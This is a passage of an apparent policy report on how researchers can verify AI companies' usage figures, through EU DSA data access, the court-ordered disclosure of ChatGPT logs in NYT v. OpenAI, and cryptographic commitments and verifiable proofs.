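The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has so far penalised companies over public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). This was the first fine under the DSA, and it was partly for obstructing researchers and partly for X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, avoided a fine over researcher access by making commitments that the Commission accepted.

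In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. The companies have a right to reply before the Commission makes a final decision. According to Verfassungsblog, DSA investigations usually take 18 to 24 months.

These cases show that the Commission will act when a company obstructs researchers. They are weaker evidence that it will do so for internal records, because companies can raise trade secret objections that don't apply to public posts. Politics could also affect enforcement, because the Commission conducts the EU's trade negotiations as well as enforcing the DSA, and the United States has treated the law as discrimination against American companies and threatened trade measures.

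### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. This was about three and a half times the threshold for designation, and 32% more than the 120.4 million OpenAI had disclosed the previous October.

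The user figures behind these designations are also usage claims, and the companies calculate them. OpenAI's total was so far above the 45 million threshold that a different definition of a user would probably not have mattered. But the gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day, reported 46.6 million users, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). A count 4% lower would have kept it below the threshold. A company this close to the threshold has a strong reason to prefer a narrow definition of a user.

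The European Commission's official announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI and the other companies four months from notification to comply with their new duties, "i.e. by January 2027". Researchers therefore could not yet use Article 40 to obtain ChatGPT data in early December. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* also gives four months but wrongly places the deadline at the end of November, only three months after the announcement.

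The designation names OpenAI Ireland Limited, so the Irish regulator will decide on requests. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to be designated, and its designation did not give researchers any right to the logs of Anthropic's Claude.

### Search results or every conversation

It is unclear whether researchers will be able to request data on all ChatGPT conversations or only on those that involve a web search. Several points support the narrower reading. The Commission used a law about search engines, and the user figure counts people who used search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the app's social network but not its private messages. Before ChatGPT was designated, Verfassungsblog had also based part of its legal case for including it on treating the search function separately from the rest.

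The broader reading relies on OpenAI's duty to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could be one of these systems. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the functions. The right of access covers the same risks, so if OpenAI has to assess how ordinary chats affect users' mental health, researchers have a good argument for requesting data about those chats.

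The difference could determine whether researchers can use the law to check a figure like OpenAI's 0.15%. Suppose that 1,500 of a million European conversations show suicidal intent, but only 200,000 of the million involve a web search, and 100 of those show such intent. A researcher limited to conversations with a search would find a rate of 0.05%, a third of the true rate, because people in distress often have no reason to look anything up. The researcher might also see only the part of a conversation that led to a search.

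No court has tested either reading. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better, because the Commission lists mental well-being among the risks that the designated services must assess. But the Snapchat precedent gives OpenAI a serious argument against that reading, and a dispute would add to the delays.

### What a selective company can still do

The law limits some of the ways a company can steer research. OpenAI will not be able to choose the researchers, restrict them to its economics team's priorities or reject a question because its staff are busy. It will also have less control over publication, because vetted researchers must make their results public. However, coordinators may take proposed non-disclosure agreements into account when they set the terms of access, so OpenAI could keep some control, depending on the wording the coordinator accepts.

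The company still extracts the data. It must tell the coordinator within three working days that it has given researchers access, but the delegated regulation doesn't require anyone to compare the delivered data with the company's full records. If Facebook had supplied its URLs dataset under these rules, the researchers would still have had to discover that half the US users were missing.

Regulators could investigate such a gap more effectively than academics can, but they would need a reason to look. Article 40 also lets them demand data and explanations of a company's algorithms to check whether it is obeying the law, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A company that deliberately removed records would therefore risk much more than in a voluntary programme.

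A company can also truthfully say it has no access to some records. The delegated regulation recognises encryption as a possible reason. If a company adopted a design like Google's Recorder system, where its servers hold only encrypted transcripts, it might have nothing readable to hand over. Other records may be deleted during the months of review. A court can order a company to preserve its logs for a lawsuit, but the delegated regulation doesn't require companies to keep logs while a researcher's application is pending.

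## The New York Times v. OpenAI: a court orders 20 million chat logs handed over

A US court has already ordered OpenAI to give outsiders 20 million ChatGPT conversations, in a lawsuit rather than under the DSA. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for building AI products from millions of news articles. Other news organisations and a group of book authors have related cases before the same federal court in Manhattan. OpenAI argues that "fair use", a US copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission, covers the training of its models (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

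The news organisations wanted the logs to find conversations in which ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The logs were also useful to OpenAI, whose defence relies partly on the claim that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to those articles.

### How the two sides agreed on a sample

In May 2024 the news organisations asked for all logs related to their content. OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily search for them. In a court filing of December 10, 2025, OpenAI (2025) explains that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, are searchable. To find every mention of The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to search a sample but disagreed about its size.

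The news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million. The right sample size depended on how rare relevant conversations were, and the news organisations and their expert put the rate at between 0.001% and 0.006%. The table shows how many relevant conversations each sample would contain at those rates, and the relative 95% margin of error on the estimated rate (about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number found).

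| Sample | Relevant conversations expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 to 1,200 | ±14% to ±6% |
| 120 million | 1,200 to 7,200 | ±6% to ±2% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 to 84,000 | ±1.7% to ±0.7% |

Twenty million conversations are enough to estimate the overall rate, but too few to learn much about a small newspaper. A newspaper whose articles accounted for 1% of the relevant conversations could expect to find between 2 and 12 conversations involving its articles.

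The news organisations accepted 20 million conversations but reserved the right to ask for more. In August 2025 they chose nearly that many from a list OpenAI had given them. OpenAI's public statement, *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), describes these as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample contained none from business, university or API customers.

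The news organisations selected the conversations themselves, so they knew which ones to expect. This gave them a check that the outside teams in Anthropic's pilot lacked. But the news organisations could choose only from conversations that OpenAI had listed.

OpenAI then spent more than two months decompressing the conversations and removing names, contact details, passwords and similar information.

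### OpenAI's offer to run the searches

In October 2025 the news organisations asked for the whole sample. OpenAI said it had agreed only to search the sample, and on October 30 it proposed a method. Both sides would agree on search terms, such as the name of a newspaper. OpenAI would also use n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that a conversation shares with an article. It would hand over the matching conversations. For the rest, more than 99.99% of the sample, it would supply only the output of classifiers that sort conversations by type of use.

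The plan was a query on behalf, like the ones Anthropic runs voluntarily, except that the news organisations would have helped write the search and received the matching conversations. OpenAI pointed out that both sides had already used n-gram matching on its training data, and that the news organisations had already accepted classifier results about ChatGPT. It said they had never explained why the plan wouldn't work, beyond a vague concern about "work product". Work product is the legal protection for a lawyer's preparations, and search terms can reveal what a lawyer is looking for.

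The plan's weakness is that the news organisations would not have seen the conversations the searches missed. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20 million conversations reproduce news articles, but 400 of those paraphrase them too loosely for n-gram matching to detect. OpenAI would hand over 600, and nothing in those 600 would reveal the other 400. Reading unmatched conversations at random would hardly help, since reading 10,000 of them would turn up an average of 0.2 missed cases. The main advantage of having the whole sample is that an expert can run different searches on it and compare the results.

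### Why the court ordered the whole sample

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, granted the news organisations' request on November 7, 2025. Wang's two-page *Order* does not discuss OpenAI's search proposal. Wang wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why removing identifying details and keeping the logs under the court's confidentiality order would not protect users. Wang also cited music publishers' California lawsuit against Anthropic, in which the judge had ordered the company to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the judge there never had to weigh users' privacy against the publishers' needs.

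On December 3 Wang refused to reconsider and gave fuller reasons. Conversations that reproduced articles were relevant to the news organisations' claims, and the others were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. So if OpenAI wanted to argue from how people generally use ChatGPT, the news organisations could also examine conversations that didn't reproduce their articles.

OpenAI appealed to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who upheld the order on January 5, 2026. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Stein found OpenAI had cited no case requiring Wang to choose the option least burdensome to users' privacy. He also found that Wang did not have to explain explicitly why she had rejected the search proposal, since she had given adequate reasons for ordering the whole sample.

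Neither judge found that OpenAI would have run the searches dishonestly or badly. Stein could overturn the order only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law, so his ruling means that Wang's choice was permissible, and another judge could choose differently. To avoid privacy problems, Wang had told the parties in May 2025 to use classifiers to study the logs of OpenAI's API customers. In an earlier New York case about the weight-loss app Noom, a different judge ordered the company to use search terms and hand over only the relevant chats.

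### The privacy objections

OpenAI mainly objected that removing names doesn't make a conversation harmless. People use ChatGPT to write intimate letters, ask about their immigration status, manage their money and develop trading strategies. OpenAI witnesses said in two sworn statements, which the company says nobody rebutted, that its process was not designed to remove private details that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical information or confidential source code. The people who wrote these conversations were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object.

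Such details can also identify a person. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. AOL had released its data to everyone, whereas the court's confidentiality order limits who may see the ChatGPT logs. But OpenAI argued that such an order doesn't prevent the initial disclosure to the opposing lawyers. It relied on a 2010 appeals court decision, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which held that a judge had gone too far by ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones.

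Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that Stein distinguished that case because it involved secret and possibly illegal recordings, while ChatGPT's users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. The distinction addresses how OpenAI got the conversations, but it is a weaker answer to the harm of exposing them, since the users had not chosen to share them with the Times's lawyers.

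OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. In September 2025, Wang had refused to give OpenAI the logs of ChatExplorer, an AI tool the Times uses. The newspaper said those logs contained confidential reporting. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025), Wang ruled that the newspaper's own use of AI was not relevant to the fair use question. This explains why the court treated the two sets of logs differently, but it doesn't make the ChatGPT users' conversations less private.

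Critics outside the company shared some of these concerns. The legal news site Above the Law, in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, argued that the order should frighten even people who want OpenAI to lose. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, instead criticised OpenAI for keeping so much data. The Times said no user's privacy was at risk, a claim that is too strong if the sworn statements about OpenAI's process are correct.

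The judges relied on three safeguards: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the confidentiality order. Only the news organisations' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire can access the data, according to OpenAI. They can search it but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant to the case. This arrangement resembles a secure research environment, except that a judge set the terms after OpenAI had refused.

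### Conversations that no longer existed

A sample drawn from stored conversations can't represent deleted ones. Suppose 60 of a million conversations reproduce news articles, a rate of 0.006%. If users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others, 30 remain among about 900,000, and the rate falls to 0.0033%. A larger sample of the surviving conversations would estimate the same misleading rate more precisely.

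The news organisations raised the problem in January 2025. Wang at first declined to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside the conversations users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order. Wang's *Order* of May 13, 2025 required OpenAI to preserve and separate all logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Stein left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

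No arrangement described so far gave outsiders this power, and it worked against users who thought their conversations were gone. OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted chats ended in the autumn of 2025, but the news organisations kept access to what it had already saved, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI no longer forced to save deleted chats*.

The order came about 17 months after the lawsuit began. The news organisations allege that OpenAI destroyed roughly a third of all user conversations in the first month of the case, but kept those from accounts named in their complaints. OpenAI said the number of conversations had been unusually low around New Year, and blamed two later spikes in deletion on technical problems.

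In January 2026, a lawyer for the newspapers also told the court that OpenAI had replaced "millions" of the selected conversations with others, apparently because it had deleted the originals. The New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, puts the number at more than one million in *Newspapers seek sanctions over allegations OpenAI deleted key evidence*. If the accusation is true, the list from August 2025 made it possible to detect the substitution. Researchers who had asked for "20 million random conversations" without such a list would have received 20 million and had no reason to suspect that any had been replaced.

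Privacy measures may have made this check harder. According to court filings described in a Particle.news summary, *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI replaced the conversations' identifiers with scrambled versions and made billions of redactions, some of which hid the names of news outlets and reporters. Two billion redactions would average 100 per conversation. Anyone without a key linking the old identifiers to the new ones would struggle to match the delivered logs to the list, and a search for a newspaper's name would miss every conversation in which OpenAI had redacted it.

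### Testimony, experts and penalties

In a lawsuit, a company's description of its records can become sworn evidence, and the other side can question the person who gave it. OpenAI's main witness on its data, Vincent Monaco, signed five sworn statements and testified on the company's behalf. According to a filing, Wang ordered a second round of questioning because Monaco had been unprepared for the first and OpenAI had obstructed it. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes the filing. The news organisations say the second session revealed that OpenAI could search its training data and logs after all. The public version of the filing blacks out what Monaco admitted.

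On July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it already had stores of searchable logs with identifying details removed, and that it misdescribed them so that the court and its opponents would settle for 20 million. If true, this would undermine the original reason for using a sample. OpenAI did not immediately respond when O'Brien and Noveck asked for comment. Wang, who had put off an earlier request for penalties in March, told the two sides to propose a timetable for their arguments. The accusations are not findings, and they come from an opponent that gains if the court believes them.

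Because courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, deleting an embarrassing conversation could still harm the company more than handing it over. The news organisations want OpenAI to pay the legal costs of obtaining the evidence. Under federal rules, a judge who finds that a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from its opponent can also tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party.

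Both sides can also hire experts to analyse the same logs. If one expert defined reproducing an article narrowly and the other defined it broadly, the court would see both figures and could ask why they differed. Judges can also exclude weak expert evidence. In 2026 Stein struck out an expert's supplemental report on whether AI output dilutes the market for human writing, after the plaintiffs chose not to defend it against OpenAI's objection.

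A court can also order a company to hand over logs from before it changed its product. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, Bloomberg Law reports in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from after that change would probably show less copying.

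Court-ordered disclosure also has limits. In February 2026 Stein overturned an order that would have made OpenAI's in-house lawyers reveal their messages about deleted training datasets (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*). Plaintiffs may therefore learn that a company deleted something but not what its lawyers said about it.

### Why researchers can't rely on lawsuits

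The court ordered OpenAI to produce the logs because they were relevant to a legal claim. A researcher who only wants to know how many ChatGPT users show suicidal intent has no such claim. Article 40 gives researchers in the EU the right to request data without suing, but not the right to question a company's engineers under oath.

Litigation is also slow and expensive. Twenty months passed between the first request for logs and Stein's ruling. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its cases against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity. Checking the 0.15% figure to within a relative margin of error of ±10% would take about 256,000 conversations, far fewer than 20 million, but the arguments over privacy and deletion would be much the same.

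The public may learn little from the logs. The news organisations can't release the data outside the court process, and both sides have asked to keep parts of their filings secret. Their lawyers are looking for evidence that helps their clients and have no duty to publish anything else they find. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the parties were still waiting in early November 2026 for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial. Stein later gave the news organisations until November 25 to seek such a ruling on their claims about ChatGPT's outputs, for which the logs matter most, with OpenAI's answer due on December 11.

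A research agreement could use some of the court's methods. The company could give researchers a list of all its conversation identifiers and let them draw the sample. It could also preserve the selected records until the study ends and have a named employee sign an account of how it made the list. Without a judge, though, the researchers would have no quick way to question that employee or punish a false answer.

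Lawsuits may also encourage companies to keep fewer readable records. In its public statement against the Times's request, OpenAI said it was developing encryption that would prevent even OpenAI from reading users' messages. As with Google's encrypted Recorder transcripts, the company would then have little to hand over to a court or to researchers.

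## Cryptographic proof that a query was answered correctly

In the New York Times case, the news organisations held a list of the conversations they had chosen, and a judge could punish OpenAI for a false answer. Cryptography can give researchers a similar record and expose some false answers without a lawsuit. The company would publish a short fingerprint of its logs each day. When a researcher asked a question months later, the company would return the answer with a proof that it had calculated it from those logs. The researcher could check the proof without reading any conversations.

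No AI company appears to offer cryptographic proof that queries on its usage data were answered correctly. Researchers have built most of the parts needed, though some are still slow or reveal too much.

### Fixing the records before anyone asks

The fingerprint is a commitment, which the company makes with a hash function. This function turns any file into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. An outsider could still uncover a short message from a plain hash by hashing likely guesses until one matched, so the company adds a long, secret random number to each conversation before hashing it.

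A billion conversations a day would produce 32 gigabytes of hashes daily. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces them to a single hash, the root. The company joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. A billion records take 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

To prove that one conversation is in the tree, the company reveals the conversation, its random number and 30 hashes from the tree, one from each round. The hashes take up 30 × 32 = 960 bytes. The researcher recalculates the root from everything the company revealed and compares it with the published root. If the company had changed a word of the conversation since that evening, the two would not match.

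The company would have to publish the root somewhere everyone sees the same version, such as a public log like the one Google uses for Recorder. Otherwise it could keep two sets of records and show each to a different audience.

The tree also lets the researcher choose the sample. If the company has committed to a billion numbered conversations, the researcher can then pick 250,000 of the numbers at random, and the company can't substitute more convenient conversations. When a user deletes a conversation, the company can erase the text and the random number but keep the hash, which reveals nothing useful without them. The researcher would still see how many of the chosen conversations had been deleted. In the New York Times case, such a record would have helped settle how many conversations OpenAI had deleted.

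### Proving a count without showing the records

The company can't prove a count this way without showing the researcher every conversation. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the company labels each conversation 1 if it shows suicidal intent and 0 if it doesn't. To hide each digit x, it picks a secret random number r and publishes only the remainder when 2ˣ × 3ʳ is divided by 23. For three conversations with the digits 1, 0 and 1 and the random numbers 5, 2 and 3, it publishes 3, 9 and 8.

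The company later announces that the digits add up to 2 and the random numbers to 10. The researcher multiplies the published numbers, 3 × 9 × 8 = 216, and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 9. The announced totals give 2² × 3¹⁰ = 236,196, which also leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The count therefore matches the hidden digits, and the researcher has not learned which conversations the company flagged.

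With numbers this small, the company could cheat, because a count of 1 and a random total of 6 also leave 9. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method could find a second match in a reasonable time. The company must also prove that every hidden digit is a 0 or a 1. Otherwise, it could give one conversation a value of −100 and cancel out a hundred others. Cryptographers have a standard zero-knowledge proof for this.

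For more complicated questions, software translates the calculation into a long list of equations, and the company proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. *PoneglyphDB* (2024) does this for queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The data holder runs a client's query on a private database and returns the result with a proof tied to an earlier commitment. Proving time typically grows in proportion to the size of the calculation, but the size of the proof grows far more slowly.

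The equations are public, so their number must not depend on the private data. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Narayan, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a program that repeatedly sorts records into groups until the groups stop changing. The number of repetitions would reveal something about the records. A version of a tool like Anthropic Insights whose answers can be proved correct might therefore have to run for a fixed number of rounds.

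A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the answer, but exact answers can still reveal private information about individuals, as the brewery example showed. The company would still need to add noise to the answers.

### Noise as an alibi

A dishonest data holder can report a false answer and blame the difference on random noise. In an example from Narayan and colleagues, a dataset contains 47 cancer patients, but the analyst would prefer 150, so he reports 150 and claims to have drawn noise of +103. Nobody can prove that he is lying, because the Laplace distribution can produce any number.

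At ε = 1, the chance of drawing noise of +103 or more is about 1 in 10⁴⁵, so nobody who learned the true count would believe the excuse. Smaller lies are much safer, and a smaller privacy budget makes large lies safer too. At ε = 0.01, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141. A company that counted 375 suicidal conversations could then report 275, and even a leak of the true count would not prove that it had cheated.

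VerDP, a system built by Narayan and colleagues, prevents the analyst from choosing the noise. A curator, who holds the data, commits to it with a hash tree and also commits to a secret random seed. The analyst runs the query, calculates the noise from the seed, and publishes the result with a proof that both steps were correct. Readers can check the proof without seeing the data or the seed.

Producing the proof for a table of counts from 63,488 records took 32 rented machines just under two hours and cost about $128. The proof was 20 kilobytes, and one machine could check it in about a second. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of records, a proof for a sample of 250,000 records would cost about $500, and one for a billion records about $2 million, at 2015 prices.

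VerDP assumes that the curator and the analyst are separate, as when a census office supplies data to a university. An AI company studying its own logs would be both. It could try thousands of seeds in private, find one that produced the noise it wanted, and commit to that one. In VerDP, the curator also creates the keys for making and checking proofs, which someone other than the prover must do. In a study of an AI company, the researcher or a third party would have to create them.

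Biswas and Cormode (2022) solve the seed problem in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* by having both sides contribute to the noise.

1. The company chooses a long series of secret bits, each 0 or 1. It publishes a commitment to each one and proves that it is a 0 or a 1.
2. The company and the researcher then toss a public coin for each bit. To do this fairly, each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and they add the two.
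3. Wherever the coin comes up 1, the company must flip its secret bit.
4. The company adds the resulting bits to the true count and publishes the total.

Suppose the company wants a high count and chooses the secret bits 1, 1, 1 and 1. If the coins come up 0, 1, 1 and 0, the bits become 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the company adds 2 instead of 4. The company gains nothing by choosing its bits dishonestly because it had to choose them before the toss. The researcher knows the coins but not the secret bits, so the noise stays hidden. The noise averages half the number of bits, and anyone can subtract that average from the published total.

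The researcher can check the total by multiplying the commitments, as in the example with remainders. In a test with a million inputs, proving that the secret bits were valid took 6.6 seconds, checking the proofs took 6.7 seconds, and tossing the coins took 5 seconds, not counting the time to send messages. Adding up the inputs took 0.2 seconds. The running time depends mainly on the number of coins, which rises as ε gets smaller.

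This method adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism. According to the formula Biswas and Cormode use, an ε of 1 with a one-in-ten-billion chance of failure requires about 2,370 coins. Their total has a standard deviation of about 24, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise at the same ε. For a count of 375 in a sample of 250,000, the verifiable noise would be slightly larger than the sampling error. That is tolerable for a question about all users, but it would make a count of five people in a small town useless. *VDDP* (2025) tries to reduce this loss of accuracy by supporting proofs for more efficient kinds of noise, in a design that splits the work among several servers.

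A company could also quit after seeing the coins. Biswas and Cormode don't count this as a breach of security, because the other side notices and ignores the output. But a company that disliked its noise could blame a server crash and ask to start again with new coins. The researcher should insist on reusing the original coins, or at least publish a record of every failed attempt.

Readers who weren't part of the coin toss might suspect the researcher of colluding with the company. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes one solution, which is to take the coins from a public source such as the US standards agency NIST, which publishes 512 random bits every minute. Five minutes of output would supply the 2,370 coins above. The company would have to commit to its secret bits before those minutes began. Users of the method can also mix in other public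 sources in case someone has tampered with one.

### Proving what the language model decided

These proofs start with a column of 0s and 1s, but a language model usually has to read the conversations to produce those labels. If the company doesn't prove that step too, it can do correct arithmetic on false labels. It could also use a weaker model than it claims. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes this danger in the case of companies that rent out models.

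Proving a language model's output requires proving billions of multiplications, which until recently was impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token (a word or part of one) for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even in September 2026, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reported an average of 526 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a much smaller model from 2019.

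Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces Anthropic's FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters for each token.

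Both systems run their proofs on a modified version of the model. Companies usually run models with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests processed at once. A proof requires exact whole numbers, so Sable replaces the model with an integer-only version. This version's top choice for the next token matches the original's 86.3% of the time.

This would be a serious drawback if the company had to serve the integer model to its customers. It matters less in a study of usage, because the company could keep its normal chatbot and use the integer model only to classify stored conversations. The researcher could measure the integer model's mistakes on WildChat beforehand, as with any other classifier.

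FlashProve's default setting also suits classification better than chat. It takes up to 1,024 tokens of text and proves only the next token. That verifies very little of a long chatbot reply, but a classifier can answer with a single token, "yes" or "no". At the speed Solberg reports for FlashProve, about 111 tokens a second, 250,000 conversations of 1,024 tokens each would take one graphics processor 27 days, or 27 processors one day.

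Running Sable on 250,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens would cost about $16,000, compared with an estimated $122 for a basic run of Anthropic's tool on a sample of that size. A large company could easily afford $16,000, but a billion conversations would cost $64 million, so a study would have to use a sample.

Privacy is the greater obstacle. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that a proof covering several users' requests reveals their prompts to everyone who checks it. Each proof also takes up about 135 megabytes for a 4,096-token request, so 250,000 of them would fill about 35 terabytes. FlashProve's proofs are smaller and hide the model's weights, because a chatbot user knows the conversation but not the model. But in a usage study, the classifier can be public while the conversation must stay secret. Someone would have to adapt one of these systems to hide the text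 and tie it to the hash tree.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove that the floating-point calculations companies actually run were done correctly, while keeping users' and companies' secrets hidden. But proving this for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the proof reveals none of these secrets is unfinished.

The attestation in Google's Recorder system doesn't cover the prompt, but a proof of classification would. The proof would apply to one exact prompt and one exact model, so a company that asked a narrower question than it had agreed to would fail the check. Hardware attestation could also cover the prompt and should take less computation, but researchers would have to trust whoever controls the machine. Either method can show that the model gave the answers, but not that they are right.

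### Checking a random subset

The company could commit to all 250,000 labels first, then prove only the classifications that the researcher picks at random. To reduce a count of 375 to 275, the company would have to change at least 100 labels from "yes" to "no". The table shows the chance that a random check would include at least one changed label, and what the check would cost with Sable at 4,096 tokens per conversation.

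| Conversations checked | Chance of catching at least one of 100 false labels | Cost of full proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | $64 |
| 2,500 | 63% | $160 |
| 7,500 | 95% | $480 |
| 11,250 | 99% | $720 |

Checking 3% of the labels would therefore catch a lie of this size 95% of the time. If the company changed only ten labels, the same check would catch it about 26% of the time, but the count would fall only from 375 to 365, which is well within the sampling error.

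The company could also let someone rerun the model on the chosen conversations, which takes less computation than producing a proof. That person would have to read private text, so this would suit an auditor bound by the company's confidentiality rules. The auditor would also need to know whether a different result came from cheating or only from rounding. Sable's integer model gives exactly the same result every time, so even one mismatch would count against the company.

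For ordinary models, *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens of output. An auditor who has the model and the text can check the fingerprints in less time than the model took to produce the answer. In tests across different types of hardware, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

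*VeriLLM* (2025) combines these ideas. The company commits to the model's intermediate results in hash trees, and a checker recalculates a random selection of them. The scheme reserves full zero-knowledge proofs, which take a lot of computation, for cases where the checker finds a mismatch and the company disputes it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an answer without rerunning the model. The company commits to all the model's intermediate results and reveals only those along a few randomly chosen paths through the model. The researcher then checks that each revealed result follows from the one before. For a model with 7 billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to produce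 a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

These savings reduce certainty, because a random check might miss a company's changes to a small part of the calculation. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values, which could contain traces of the conversation. This is a lesser form of the privacy problem with rerunning the model.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even a complete proof shows only that the stated method, applied to the committed records, gives the published answer. The company could still have committed to records that aren't genuine, or left some out.

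If the company deletes embarrassing conversations or adds harmless fakes before it publishes the root that evening, every later proof will still be valid, because the hash function works on any text, real or invented.

The daily commitment makes this kind of cheating harder because the company has to decide what to remove each day, before it knows what researchers will ask, and can't change that decision later. This works well for unusual questions, such as how often people ask Claude about a particular pesticide, but poorly for questions about suicidal intent, because OpenAI can predict them and already detects such conversations as they happen in order to send them to safer models.

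The value of a commitment also depends on when the company makes it. If Facebook had committed to its URLs table after dropping the US users without a political score, it could have supplied valid proofs of misleading figures. The proven calculation would have had to include the rule that dropped those users if Facebook had committed to its original records instead, and researchers could have read the rule and objected to it. A company should therefore commit to its logs as early as possible, before its staff clean or filter them.

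Biswas and Cormode use a stricter standard that counts a data holder as cheating if it leaves out a person's input, even if it follows every later step correctly. Each person publishes a commitment to their own input, so the holder can't drop it unnoticed. Chatbot users don't publish such commitments today. An app could make them on the user's device, but it would need to be one that the company under study didn't control.

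## Finding out whether records were left out

A commitment shows that a company has not changed its logs since it published their fingerprint, but it doesn't show that the logs include every conversation. To check whether any are missing, outsiders need to know something about what the logs should contain. They can learn this from users, from their own conversations with the model, or from other data on how people use AI.

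### Receipts

A chatbot company could give users a receipt for every conversation. It would sign a hash of the conversation and the date, and the user's app would keep the signed copy. Once the company had published the root of that day's hash tree, the app would ask for the hashes that connect the conversation to the root. If the company couldn't supply them, the signed copy would be evidence that the company had received the conversation and left it out. Public logs of websites' security certificates already issue signed promises of this kind.

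The signature matters because a user could otherwise invent a conversation and claim that it was missing. ChatGPT users can already export their histories. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) draws on complete exports from 1,252 people, containing 202,590 conversations. Such files show what should be in the logs, but a company could dispute them because anyone can edit them.

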